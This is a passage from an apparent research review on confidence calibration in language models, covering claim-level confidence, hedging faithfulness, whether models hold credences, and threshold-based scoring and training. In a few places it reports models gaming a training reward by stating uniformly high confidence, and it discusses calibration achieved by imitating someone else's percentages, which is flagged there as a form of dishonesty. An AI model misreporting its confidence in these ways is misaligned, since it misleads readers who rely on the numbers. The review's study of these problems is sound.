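| Method | ECE-M, mixed topics | Rank correlation, mixed topics | ECE-M, biographies | Rank correlation, biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
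| Untrained model | 0.060 | 0.09 | 0.241 | 0.01 |
| LUQ | 0.215 | 0.57 | 0.295 | 0.64 |
| LoVeC | 0.025 | 0.57 | 0.042 | 0.65 |

On mixed topics, the untrained model looks well calibrated, but its confidence scores barely separate true sentences from false ones. Like Mistral, it may have given nearly every sentence about the same number. On the biographies, it was poorly calibrated too. LUQ ranks the sentences about as well as LoVeC, but its numbers are far from the factual scores. LoVeC's main gains over LUQ are that its scale is usable and it ran about 20 times faster. Combining the two methods improved the rank correlation by about five more points.

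*Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) studied confidence in individual claims and found that training accuracy and confidence with one reward worked badly. As the model improved, most of its claims became true, so stating high confidence everywhere became an easy way to earn reward. About 95% of its confidences ended up above 0.9. The reward also applied to a whole answer, so when two answers contained different claims, the difference in their rewards mostly reflected which claims were true rather than how well the confidences fit them.

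They solved this by keeping the claims fixed. They had another model correct only the confidences in an answer, then trained the original model to prefer the corrected version. In a later stage they trained only the claims, with a reward of 0.4 for each true claim and −0.6 for each false one. A claim with probability $p$ of being true therefore adds $p - 0.6$ on average, so including it raises the expected reward only if $p$ is above 0.6.

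On FactBench, a set of questions that call for long factual answers, Llama 3.1 8B reached 84.4% accuracy with this method, compared with 77.1% for an earlier method that rewards factual answers without training confidence. The AUROC for separating true claims from false ones rose from 0.541 in the original model to 0.667, compared with 0.621 for the best version with a single reward. On biographies, accuracy rose from 45.7% in the original model to 65.9%, but ECE worsened from 0.124 to 0.189. Liu and Wang attribute the original model's good ECE mainly to its uniformly low confidence in claims that were often false. This can't be the whole explanation, because uniform confidence would give an AUROC of 0.5, and the original model's was 0.691, slightly better than the trained model's 0.676.

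Agreement can also supply a confidence for each claim without any training, but its calibration depends on how agreement is measured. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) compared several scores for claims in biographies written by five models. Scoring a claim by whether other text from the model implies it gave an ECE between 0.10 and 0.15, while scoring it only by whether the text avoids contradicting it gave an ECE between 0.16 and 0.61. The second method can count an answer that never mentions someone's birthplace as support for a false claim about it, because the answer doesn't contradict the claim.

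### From claims back to one number

Many uses still require one number for the whole answer. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a calibrated 0.85 for a claim means an expected error rate of about 15%, whereas 0.85 for a whole response averages over very different sentences. To get a single number, the paper uses the mean or the minimum of the claims' confidences, which can differ greatly. Suppose the model had given the following invented confidences to its claims about the Tay Bridge.

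| Claim | Confidence | True? |
|---|---|---|
| Thomas Bouch designed the bridge | 0.98 | Yes |
| It fell on 28 December 1879 | 0.95 | Yes |
| A passenger train was crossing it | 0.95 | Yes |
| The cross-bracing was too weak for the gale | 0.85 | Yes |
| It had been open for three years | 0.40 | No |

The five confidences have a mean of 0.83, a minimum of 0.40 and a product of 0.30. The mean estimates the share of claims that are true, which is 4/5, or 0.80. The product estimates the chance that the strict grader will accept the answer, but only if the claims are right or wrong independently. Without that assumption, if the individual confidences are correct, the chance that all five claims are true could be from 0.13 up to the minimum, 0.40.

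*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared two ways of combining the confidences of a solution's steps, taking their minimum or their product, on competition mathematics. Training used only the final outcome of each solution. The minimum gave better confidences for the individual steps, while the product gave better calibration for the whole response.

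The original stated confidence of 90% was 10 percentage points too high when judged by the share of true claims. But that share depends on what else the answer contains. If the model had added five true facts about the bridge's length and location, nine of its ten claims would have been true and 90% would have been exactly right, even though its explanation of the collapse would have been no better.

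### Which claims matter most

In a simple share, the cause of the collapse also counts no more than the name of the designer. In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) measured how much this equal weighting can hide. They took long answers to 6,733 questions and had GPT-4o change or remove the most important piece of information in each. One altered answer called Geronimo a leader of the Sioux instead of the Apache but was otherwise almost unchanged.

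For questions with a single answer, falsifying the key claim lowered the average share of supported claims only from 82.6% to 76.6%, because each answer contained about 22 claims. Wanner and colleagues had GPT-4o label each claim as vital, okay or less important. Among the vital claims alone, the supported share fell from 72.8% to 48.7%. The labels helped much less with open-ended requests such as a biography, where the supported share of vital claims fell only from 82.7% to 75.4%. GPT-4o labelled about 11 claims in each of these answers as vital, and it isn't clear whether someone's birthplace matters more than their occupation.

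An answer can be entirely true and still fail to answer the question. Removing the key information left the share of supported claims almost unchanged, at 82.8%. If confidence tracks only whether the claims are true, readers can't use it to detect an omission. Measuring omissions requires a list of what a good answer should contain. *Beyond Precision* (2026) scores answers by how much of such a list they cover, weighting central facts more heavily than peripheral ones.

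*MAD-Fact* (2025) collects reference answers from several strong models and gives more weight to claims that appear in more of them. This is easy to automate, but it measures what models usually include, which may not be what a particular reader needs. Wanner and colleagues leave the choice of weights open, and suggest that it depends on users' preferences and the type of question.

For the Tay Bridge, the choice makes a large difference. Suppose the claim that answers the question has a weight of 6 and the other four have a weight of 1 each. If the question is why the bridge fell, the true claims carry 9 of the 10 points, so the answer's quality is 0.90 and the stated 90% is exactly right. If the question is how long the bridge had been open, the false claim has the weight of 6, and the same five claims score 0.40. Two people who both ask why it fell could also want different weights. The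 mistake about the three years would matter to an engineer studying how quickly the braces worked loose, but a schoolchild could ignore it.

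## The view that confidence should report what the model believes

A model's beliefs about the Tay Bridge don't depend on what the reader needs, though the quality of its answer partly does. Some researchers want confidence to report those beliefs. On this view, if the model's credence, or degree of belief, that the bridge's cross-bracing was too weak is 70%, it should state 70%, even if the claim is false.

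### The case from honesty

A model can be calibrated without reporting anything about itself. Suppose it has learned from a careful historian who gives 80% confidence to her claims about dates and 60% to her claims about causes. If the model's own answers are right 80% of the time on dates and 60% on causes, it can be calibrated by copying her percentages. It would then state 80% both for a date it knows perfectly and for one it picked almost at random.

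When Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to state its confidence as percentages, they warned that a model could be calibrated by "simply imitating a calibrated individual", which would be a kind of dishonesty (quoted in Keeling and Street, 2024, *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*). Their own labels had a similar weakness, because they did not reflect how sure GPT-3 was of each individual answer.

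Proper scoring rules don't remove the problem, because they reward a copied number as much as an equally accurate one that reports what the model believes.

### Whether the words match the model's uncertainty

Researchers call an expression of confidence faithful if it matches the model's own uncertainty. Yona and colleagues (2024) proposed a measure of this, which Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, explain and use. For each claim $i$, a language model judges how certain the wording sounds, giving a number $D_i$ between 0 and 1. The model's own confidence $C_i$ is the share of its repeated answers that don't contradict the claim. The faithfulness of an answer with $n$ claims is

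$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |D_i - C_i|$$

If a model says that weak bracing definitely brought the bridge down, but only 14 of its 20 repeated answers are consistent with that claim, the claim on its own scores 0.70.

To score a model, Yona and colleagues group its answers by confidence and give each group equal weight. A model that always sounds certain scores about 0.5, because it does well on the high-confidence groups and badly on the low-confidence ones. Three open models tested by Eikema and colleagues scored 0.52 or 0.53, and asking them to express uncertainty raised their scores only to 0.55–0.59.

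Eikema and colleagues then added a hedge to each of the models' own answers to match the answer's confidence, such as "likely" for 0.55 to 0.70, and trained the models on the hedged answers. This raised the scores to between 0.71 and 0.79. For the largest model, accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points, depending on the dataset. The hedged answers can sound odd. For example, when asked who directed *Two of Us*, the trained model replied that Bryan Elsley was unlikely to have directed it.

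This training assumes that "likely" should mean to a model what it means to people. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested the weaker requirement that a model use each hedge consistently, even if not in the sense people do. They measured the average confidence behind each hedge for 13 models on 11 datasets. This average differed from the model's actual confidence by 0.08 to 0.16 on new questions from the same dataset, and by 0.12 to 0.29 on questions from other datasets. Most models seemed to rank their hedges in a similar order across datasets, but largely because the rankings included unhedged sentences. Without those sentences, the average rank correlation for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27.

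Both studies estimate the model's belief from its repeated answers, so the target is very close to the agreement rate. Calling this target a belief requires some reason to think that repeated answers reveal what the model believes.

### Whether models have credences, and how to measure them

Keeling and Street ask what researchers mean when they attribute credences to language models, whether such credences exist, and whether current methods measure them.

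Their semantic claim is that researchers who attribute confidence to models generally mean it literally. Researchers attribute confidence about film directors and many other subjects, whereas token probabilities concern which token comes next. This counts against reading "confidence" as shorthand for token probabilities. Engineers who want only calibration could use the word for any useful number obtained from a model. But that reading doesn't fit researchers who say they want honest models, because it would give them no reason to worry about imitation.

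Keeling and Street's metaphysical claim is that models plausibly have credences, meaning states that help to cause behaviour, as human beliefs do. The evidence in 2024 was inconclusive. A model's statement that it is 75% sure is weak evidence of such a state, because models learn to reproduce the way people talk about their beliefs. Stronger evidence comes from small networks that predict from a model's internal activations, better than chance, whether a sentence is true. But desires would also pass this test if their strength correlated with the truth, and a state that resembles belief might not come in degrees, as credences do.

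Keeling and Street's epistemic claim is that current methods may fail to measure credences even if models have them. A model's stated percentage is randomly sampled, so it could differ on another run. Sampling repeatedly shows how often each answer appears, but users can change those frequencies by adjusting the temperature or discarding unlikely tokens. Keeling and Street suggest using a temperature of 1, as training typically does, and discarding no tokens. They still see no established mechanism that would make the frequencies match the credences.

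A different problem with token probabilities is that they apply to words, while credences apply to propositions. Suppose someone asks a model whether weak bracing brought down the Tay Bridge, and the next token is "Yes" with probability 0.50, "Sure" with 0.10, "No" with 0.15, "Probably" with 0.20 and something irrelevant with 0.05. Keeling and Street consider three rules for turning these probabilities into a credence.

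| Rule | Calculation | Credence |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Yes" | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Probability of all words meaning yes | 0.50 + 0.10 | 0.60 |
| The same, as a share of all words meaning yes or no | 0.60/0.75 | 0.80 |

The first rule leaves out "Sure", which means the same as "Yes". Under the second, the credences in yes and no add up to only 0.75. The third leaves out "Probably", although that word expresses a degree of belief. There is no obvious way to combine the 0.20 probability of writing "Probably" with the uncertainty the word conveys. Rewording the question can also change all three results.

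### What coherent beliefs would require

Even if researchers can't observe a model's credences directly, they can check whether its confidences could be anyone's credences. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, do this by comparing a model with an ideal believer. They use credence only as a standard and don't assume that the model has coherent beliefs.

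The ideal believer considers all the ways the world might be and has a single probability measure $P$ over them. The correct answer to question $x$, written $A_x$, varies from one possible world to another. The credence that $y$ is the correct answer is

$$c(x, y) = P(A_x = y)$$

Since every question uses the same $P$, credences in related answers must be consistent with each other. Someone who treats inconsistent confidences as fair betting prices can be made to lose money for certain. For example, suppose a question has four possible answers, only one of which can be right, and the model gives each a confidence of 0.80. Buying a ticket on each answer that pays $1 if that answer is right would cost $3.20 in total and return only $1.

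Comparing a model with this ideal requires an estimate of $c$. Work on agreement usually assumes, without saying so, that the frequency with which a model gives an answer equals its credence in it. Matta and colleagues state this assumption explicitly. If $g(x, y)$ is the probability that a sampled answer to $x$ has meaning $y$, the assumption is

$$g(x, y) = c(x, y)$$

Rational people don't behave this way. By Matta and colleagues' own definition, a rational agent gives the answer it has the highest credence in, so someone who is 70% sure that the bracing failed would name the bracing all 20 times, not 14. Sampling makes a model's answers vary, but the variation matches the model's uncertainty about the world only if training has made it do so.

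Matta and colleagues use three tests of coherence:

- Confidences in all the different answers to a question must add up to 1. This applies only if exactly one answer is right, so it would be unfair for the question about headache drugs.
- Confidences must multiply correctly. To say when the designer of the Tay Bridge was born, a model must identify Thomas Bouch and then know when he was born. If its confidence is 0.8 in the first step and 0.5 in the second step given the first, its confidence in the whole answer should be 0.4.
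- Confidence must not fall when a question becomes easier. A model should be at least as confident about when Bouch was born, once told that he was the designer, as it was about the original question.

They applied these tests to three kinds of confidence from an open Qwen model with 30 billion parameters. The first was the probability the model stated, the second compared its token probabilities for "True" and "False" when it judged its own answer, and the third was the agreement among 16 of its answers.

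On 1,500 factual questions, the stated confidences in different answers to the same question should have added up to 1, but their total was off by 5.06 on average. The total for token-based confidences was off by 4.13. A total can't fall more than 1 below its target, so the totals were usually far too high. Agreement-based confidences met this target automatically, because they are the shares of the different answers, which always add up to 1.

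Agreement did worse on the two-step questions. It missed the product rule by 0.257 on average, about as much as token-based confidence (0.268), and it was higher on the harder version of the question in 31.0% of cases. Stated confidence missed the product rule by only 0.060. Matta and colleagues explain that stated and token-based confidences are mostly saturated, clustering at the extremes, especially near 1. A model that states 0.99 for everything would appear coherent on both tests, because the product of two of its confidences is 0.98, close to 0.99, and its confidence never falls on an easier question. But if it gave six different answers to one question, its confidences would add up to 5.94.

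The 31% figure, however, may count some coherent beliefs as violations. Suppose a model is 90% sure that Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed the Tay Bridge and knows exactly when Brunel was born. It will be about 90% confident in its answer to the original question. If it then learns that the designer was Bouch, whose birth date it barely knows, its confidence might fall to 40%. The model was wrong about the designer, but its beliefs were coherent, and a rational person would react the same way. The test counts the drop as a violation because it assumes that naming the designer only makes the question easier, but doing so can also correct a confident mistake. The model would fail the product test as well. Both tests would avoid this problem if they used only questions whose first step the model gets right.

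The experiments' temperature of 0.5 also matters, because it exaggerates the model's preferences. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model with coherent credences has probabilities of 0.7 for the right designer, 0.8 for the right birth date given the designer, and therefore 0.56 for the whole answer. If each question has only two possible one-word answers, these probabilities become 0.84, 0.94 and 0.62 at a temperature of 0.5. The first two now multiply to 0.80, which is 0.18 higher than the third, although the model's beliefs haven't changed.

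Five other models violated the easier-question rule in 14% to 40% of cases. The standard errors were 7 to 9 percentage points, which implies that each figure comes from about 40 questions or fewer. Matta and colleagues acknowledge that a violation can mean either that the model's beliefs are incoherent or that the method measures them inaccurately. They consider both equally damaging for anyone who wants to use the numbers as probabilities. But the difference is crucial for the view that confidence should report beliefs, because better measurement could fix only the second problem.

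### Different confidences from the same model

At least some of the incoherence comes from how the probabilities are measured. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) gave models 160 short texts, each with three possible labels. For every label, they asked whether it applied and, separately, whether it did not. The two probabilities should add up to 1. When measured by token probabilities, Qwen3.8-27B missed this total by 0.293 on average and gave "no" the higher probability on both questions in 196 of 480 pairs. When the same model stated its probabilities, it missed by 0.122 on average, and favoured "yes" on both questions in 47 pairs and "no" on both in only 10.

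If both sets of numbers come from the same beliefs, at least one method distorts those beliefs. Li and colleagues found smaller errors with Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. Its error was 0.064, still about five times what random variation between identical requests would explain.

Stated confidence is also only weakly correlated with token probabilities across individual questions. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two for 30 open models on eight classification tasks. When both were averaged within each combination of model, task and prompt, their correlation was 0.48. Across individual questions it averaged only 0.135, and a correlation of that size would explain about 2% of the variation in either measure. The question-level correlation is the one that matters when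 deciding whether to trust a particular answer.

A low correlation doesn't prove that the models are hiding what they believe. If a model rates its confidence at 9 or 10 out of 10 for nearly everything, those ratings vary too little to correlate strongly with anything. Zhang and colleagues also stress that token probabilities are only a stand-in for internal confidence and can be wrong. But their experiments with prompts are harder to reconcile with honest reporting. Adding criticism, approval or irrelevant text before the question raised the stated confidence and weakened its connection with token probabilities. Asking the models to base their numbers on their internal probabilities didn't significantly help.

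A model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have given it. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six open models the same answers to multiple-choice questions, either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message. Average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer appeared to be the model's own, depending on how the researchers asked for the model's confidence. For GPT-5.2, the difference was 8 to 22 points. The open models showed a similar pattern on questions without answer options.

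This may be less irrational than it seems. The truth of a claim doesn't depend on who makes it, but who makes it can be evidence of whether it's true. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats having given an answer as a sign that it had good grounds for it. That would be a sensible inference if the model had chosen the answer, but the researchers had inserted each of the four options in turn. The models' confidences in the four options added up on average to between 198% and 315% when each option appeared as their own answer, and to between 135% and 243% when it came from the user. False evidence about what they had said could therefore explain part of the excess over 100%, but not all of it. It may also have inflated the stated totals that Matta and colleagues measured, because their model judged each answer just after giving it.

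The models were better calibrated when the answers appeared to come from the user, so Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend asking for confidence that way. This is good advice for anyone who wants calibration, but better calibration doesn't show which of the two confidence numbers reflects what the model believes.

### An internal signal that affects behaviour

Beliefs are supposed to influence what their holder does, and the evidence that models' confidence does this has improved since Keeling and Street wrote. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions and recorded the models' confidence. They then asked the same questions again with an added option to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its earlier confidence predicted which ones, with an effect about ten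 times as large as that of question difficulty or any other alternative the researchers tested.

They also changed the internal activations of Gemma 3 27B, an open model. They averaged its activations over 25 questions on which it strongly preferred an answer to abstaining, did the same for 25 on which its preference was weak, and subtracted the second average from the first. Adding this difference to the activations on new questions, to raise confidence, reduced abstention to as low as 7.0%, while subtracting it, to lower confidence, increased abstention to as high as 66.5%.

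Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence from abstaining towards the real answers, and 26% to a change in how much confidence the model needed before it would answer. The 67% figure is partly circular, because their measure of the shift includes the fall in the probability of the abstention option. Gemma always chose the most probable option, so moving probability away from abstaining is almost the same as abstaining less. The first experiment avoids this problem because the researchers measured confidence before the models had the option to abstain. Together, the two experiments are good evidence that models contain something like confidence and act on it, which is part of what Keeling and Street require of a credence.

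The internal state behind a model's confidence may not be a single number. Stated confidence and token-based confidence correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4, yet each helped predict abstention even when the other was already known. In Gemma, the activations just before the answer explained 39% of the variation in stated confidence and 58% of the variation in token-based confidence, and much of the variation they explained in one measure was unrelated to the other. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that both measures are incomplete readings of a richer internal state. If so, a single credence may be unable to capture that state, just as one number can't give both the length and width of a box.

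### Honest reports of bad beliefs

The internal activations that guided Gemma's behaviour also separated right answers from wrong ones poorly, with an AUROC of 0.59, where 0.5 is chance.

The main objection to using belief as the target is that a faithful report of a bad belief does not reflect the quality of the response, which is what Tao and colleagues wanted a standard for confidence to do. Suppose the model is 95% sure, wrongly, that the Tay Bridge had been open for three years when it fell. Stating 95% would be honest, but it would badly mislead a reader who relied on it.

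Supporters can reply that honesty and accuracy are separate duties. A witness who sincerely misremembers a date has made a mistake but hasn't lied. Eikema and colleagues build this separation into their method. They leave correctness to earlier training and teach the model only to express the uncertainty it already has.

The separation also helps diagnose what has gone wrong. Suppose two models report 90% confidence but are right 60% of the time. A calibration test gives both the same bad result. But the first really is 90% sure and needs better knowledge or judgement, while the second is only 60% sure and needs to report its confidence honestly.

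This is a good reason for developers to care about credences, but it matters less to readers, because either model's 90% misleads them equally. A reader who knew that such answers had been right 60% of the time could correct either number without knowing what the model believed.

Developers can tell the two models apart only if they can measure belief independently of the model's stated confidence. The most common measure is agreement among sampled answers. If sampling frequencies equal credences, the model's credence in its explanation of the Tay Bridge collapse is 0.70, and its stated 90% is an exaggeration. If they don't, its credence could still be 0.90, and more samples wouldn't reveal it.

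## The view that confidence should serve the reader's decision

A reader can use a confidence number without knowing what the model believes. The number matters because it affects whether the reader relies on an answer, checks it or ignores it. Some researchers therefore judge confidence by the decisions it leads to. On this view, whether a number is right depends on how it is used.

Suppose that a model's answers at 90% confidence are right only 76% of the time. A reader who needs only an even chance of being right would accept these answers whether the true rate was 90% or 76%, and a reader who needs 95% would reject them either way. The error harms only readers whose requirement lies between 76% and 90%, because they accept answers they would have rejected had they known the true rate.

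### A penalty to match each threshold

*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, which proposed telling a model in advance how confident it must be, would add an instruction to each test question: answer only if you are more than $t$ confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. If the model's best answer has probability $p$ of being right, answering earns on average

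$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

An answer's average score is positive exactly when its chance of being right, $p$, is greater than the threshold, $t$. For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is $t/(1-t) = 3$ points. (*Why Language Models Hallucinate* mistakenly gives it as 2.) An answer with an 80% chance of being right then earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, and one with a 70% chance loses 0.2.

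Ordinary marking corresponds to a threshold of 0, where a wrong answer loses no points and a guess can only help. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks that the paper examined in September 2025 gave no credit for "I don't know". On such tests, a model that always guesses outscores an otherwise identical one that abstains when unsure. Some exams for people penalise wrong answers, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT.

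The paper argues for stating the confidence threshold. A single model can then do best under every penalty by adjusting its behaviour, whereas if the penalty is hidden, a bold model scores best under some penalties and a cautious one under others. The paper calls this behavioural calibration. At every threshold $t$, the model should give the most useful response in which it is at least $t$ confident, though it need not state its confidence as a number. If asked how long the Tay Bridge had been open, it might say "three years" at a low threshold, "between one and four years" at a higher one and "I don't know" at a higher one still.

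Some models respond to confidence thresholds without special training. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B abstained more often when they gave it a higher threshold. With no threshold, it answered when its confidence was above about 39%. If that confidence were calibrated, this would be the best policy for a test that deducts 0.63 points per mistake.

Ideally the penalty would reflect the harm a mistake does, but the paper describes this as impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. It allows thresholds that are somewhat arbitrary or even random. Tests that use such thresholds can show whether a model follows them, but someone still has to work out which threshold a particular reader needs.

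### From thresholds to a scoring rule

A developer who doesn't know the reader's threshold can average over possible thresholds. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* does this for a model that states a confidence $q$ with its answer. A reader accepts the answer if their threshold is $q$ or lower, and otherwise treats it as "I don't know".

The paper first rescales the points so that they stay between −1 and 1. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −1 and abstaining earns $2t - 1$. Answering now earns $2p - 1$ on average, so it still pays exactly when $p$ exceeds $t$. If all thresholds between 0 and 1 are equally likely and $c$ is the verdict, the average reward is

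$$\int_0^q (2c-1)\,dt + \int_q^1 (2t-1)\,dt = 2cq - q^2 = c - (q-c)^2$$

This is the RLCR reward, which gives one point for a right answer and subtracts the Brier penalty. The formula therefore follows from aiming either to make confidence equal the chance of being right or to serve readers whose thresholds are evenly spread.

The reward depends on what is assumed about readers, so choosing a scoring rule means guessing who will read the answers. If most thresholds lie near 0 or near 1, the average is a form of the logarithmic score. Unlike the logarithmic score with a one-point bonus, this form never makes giving up worthwhile, because a right answer never earns less than a wrong one at the same confidence.

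Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, average the original points without rescaling them. Their Behavioral Alignment Score gives a right answer at confidence $s$ a value of $s$, and a wrong one

$$s - \int_0^s \frac{1}{1-t}\,dt + \int_0^s 1\,dt - s = s + \ln(1-s)$$

which is the penalty $-t/(1-t)$ added up over all thresholds from 0 to $s$. At a confidence of 0.9, a right answer scores 0.9 and a wrong one −1.40. At 0.99, a wrong one scores −3.62. Stating the true probability is still the best policy, but the penalty has no limit, so the formula cannot allow a confidence of exactly 100%.

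Both averages treat all thresholds as equally common, but they compare readers differently. In the original points, a right answer earns every reader 1 point, while a mistake loses 1 point for a reader with a threshold of 0.5 and 99 points for a reader with a threshold of 0.99. After rescaling, the gap between a right and a wrong answer is 2 points for every reader. No data could show which comparison is fairer. The choice doesn't affect the best confidence to state, but it can affect which of two imperfect models scores better.

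Wu and colleagues tested twelve models, most of them now old, asking each for an answer and a confidence. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, every model scored below 0, from −0.48 to −3.86. Never answering scores 0, so readers would have done better on average to ignore the models than to act on their stated confidence. On multiple-choice medical questions, all twelve scored above 0.

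The score also separated models that expected calibration error (ECE) could not. On SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Medium had almost the same ECE (0.681 and 0.688) and similar accuracy, but they scored −2.97 and −1.26. More of Llama's wrong answers had confidence close to 100%. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) reports the same problem in AI agents, whose stated and sampling-based confidences scored very badly because some failed attempts had near-certain confidence. According to the paper, a single such failure can dominate the score.

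Correcting Llama's confidences with a set of graded answers raised its score from −2.97 to 0.02 and cut its ECE to 0.015. The correction removed the harm but added little benefit. A model that stated its overall accuracy of 19.4% for every answer would also score 0.02, although its confidence would not help anyone choose between answers.

### Training models to respect a threshold

The simplest way to train behavioural calibration is to put a random threshold in each question and apply the matching penalty. This method failed when the behaviourally calibrated reinforcement learning paper tried it with Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The model refused about as often at every threshold, and it refused too much even when wrong answers carried no penalty.

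Training the model to state a confidence worked much better. The table gives results on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems. The threshold is 0.5, and a decision counts as right if the model gives a correct answer or withholds a wrong one.

| Model | Accuracy if it always answers | AUROC | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, correctness only | 36.1% | 0.79 | 38.8% |
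| Qwen3-4B, evenly spread thresholds | 39.5% | 0.90 | 78.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, thresholds mostly near 0 and 1 | 36.4% | 0.85 | 77.1% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 68.0% | 0.71 | 71.8% |

The second model would have made the right decision 60.5% of the time by always abstaining, so using its confidence added about 18 percentage points. GPT-5 would have made the right decision 68.0% of the time by always answering, so using its confidence added only about 4 points.

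The paper also tested the mathematics-trained model on SimpleQA, where its calibration error fell from 0.82 to 0.46, and concluded that calibration is a skill that transfers to new subjects. But the model answered only 5.8% of the questions correctly and made the right decision on 54.0%, while refusing every question would have been the right decision on 94.2%. The transfer was therefore far from sufficient for a reader with a threshold of 0.5.

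*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) explains why training on random thresholds had failed. The usual algorithm samples several responses to a question, subtracts their average reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose half the responses are wrong and half are abstentions. The rewards are −1 and 0 at a threshold of 0.5, and −9 and 0 at a threshold of 0.9. Both pairs become −1 and +1 after the division, so the model gets the same training signal whether the penalty for a mistake is 1 point or 9. Most groups of responses contained only one or two different rewards, so this happened most of the time.

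Their method leaves out the division. Large penalties could then destabilise training, so the method gradually shrinks all the rewards at high thresholds. This doesn't change when answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining. Across eight benchmarks, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 made a 4-billion-parameter model abstain on about 49% of questions instead of 19%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, which is still below the 90% that the higher threshold implies.

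The shortfall was worst on obscure facts. On SimpleQA-Verified, a checked version of SimpleQA, a 30-billion-parameter model trained this way was right 8.3% of the time when it had to answer. Over ten thresholds from 0 to 0.9, its accuracy fell short of the threshold by 0.368 on average. If its accuracy had stayed at 8.3%, the average shortfall would have been 0.375. Higher thresholds made the model answer less often but hardly made its answers more reliable.

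He and colleagues compared their method with RLCR by applying the same thresholds to RLCR's stated confidences. At 4 billion parameters, their method missed the thresholds by less, but RLCR scored higher when useful answers also counted. At 30 billion, their method did better on both measures. It also allowed finer control, because the RLCR model stated confidence only in steps of 0.1, so thresholds of 0.82 and 0.88 had the same effect.

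Meeting an accuracy threshold on average doesn't guarantee that each answer meets it. If a model gives 80 answers with a 95% chance of being right and 20 with a 40% chance, its expected accuracy is 84%. This meets an 80% threshold, but a reader who needs each answer to have at least an 80% chance of being right should reject the 20 less reliable ones.

Some current benchmarks report mistakes separately from right answers, so readers can see the errors that guessing adds. One is AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions from the testing company Artificial Analysis. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 4.2% on the version updated in November 2026. This was the lowest rate among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. A low rate shows caution, but behavioural calibration also requires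 a model to answer more freely for readers who can tolerate more mistakes.

### What people predict after reading

A single threshold suits a question with one answer. But someone who reads a page about the Tay Bridge may later need to know why it fell, when it fell or who designed it, and the page could be reliable on one of these points and unreliable on another.

*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines calibration through the reader. A person reads the model's text and later assigns a probability to each possible answer to a related question. The model is calibrated for that person if the person's forecasts are calibrated. This definition doesn't require assigning a confidence to the whole text or dividing it into claims.

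They trained Llama 2 7B in two stages:

1. The model wrote many paragraphs on the same topic. A stronger language model summarised them in one paragraph, with confidence statements based on how often each claim appeared. Llama then learned to write such summaries directly.
2. The model wrote a paragraph on the topic of a trivia question. A simulated reader used the paragraph to forecast the answer, and the model's reward was the logarithm of the probability that this reader gave to the right answer.

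The simulated reader consisted of two smaller networks. One listed the possible answers in the paragraph, and the other gave each a probability. In one example, the trained model wrote that a book in which a boy hides in an apple barrel had a 75% chance of being *Treasure Island* and a 15% chance of being *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*.

The table compares this training with training for factual accuracy alone. The first two result columns come from people who read paragraphs about trivia, and the last comes from a simulated reader given paragraphs about science exam questions.

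| Training | Accuracy, trivia | ECE, trivia | ECE, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy only | 59.6% | 0.404 | 0.439 |
| Stage 1 only | 57.4% | 0.163 | 0.313 |
| Both stages | 60.1% | 0.116 | 0.213 |

In the first row, accuracy and ECE add up to almost exactly 1, which means readers were nearly certain of whatever they read. Most of the improvement on trivia came in the first stage, when the model first learned to express doubt. On biographies, a task not used in training, accuracy per claim rose from 39.9% to 46.8% and ECE fell from 0.601 to 0.266. Band and colleagues attribute some of the gain in accuracy to vaguer claims, which are easier to get right.

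The readers' task was easier than it would be in ordinary use. Band and colleagues told them to ignore what they already knew about the answer, and many of the confidence statements were plain percentages, so readers could often copy the number from the text.

### What "likely" means to different readers

People usually express doubt in words, and researchers have studied how others interpret these words for over half a century. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) describes a review of 20 studies covering 52 expressions. Average interpretations of most expressions were similar across populations, but "possible" was the notable exception. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people use and understand "possible" to mean probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%.

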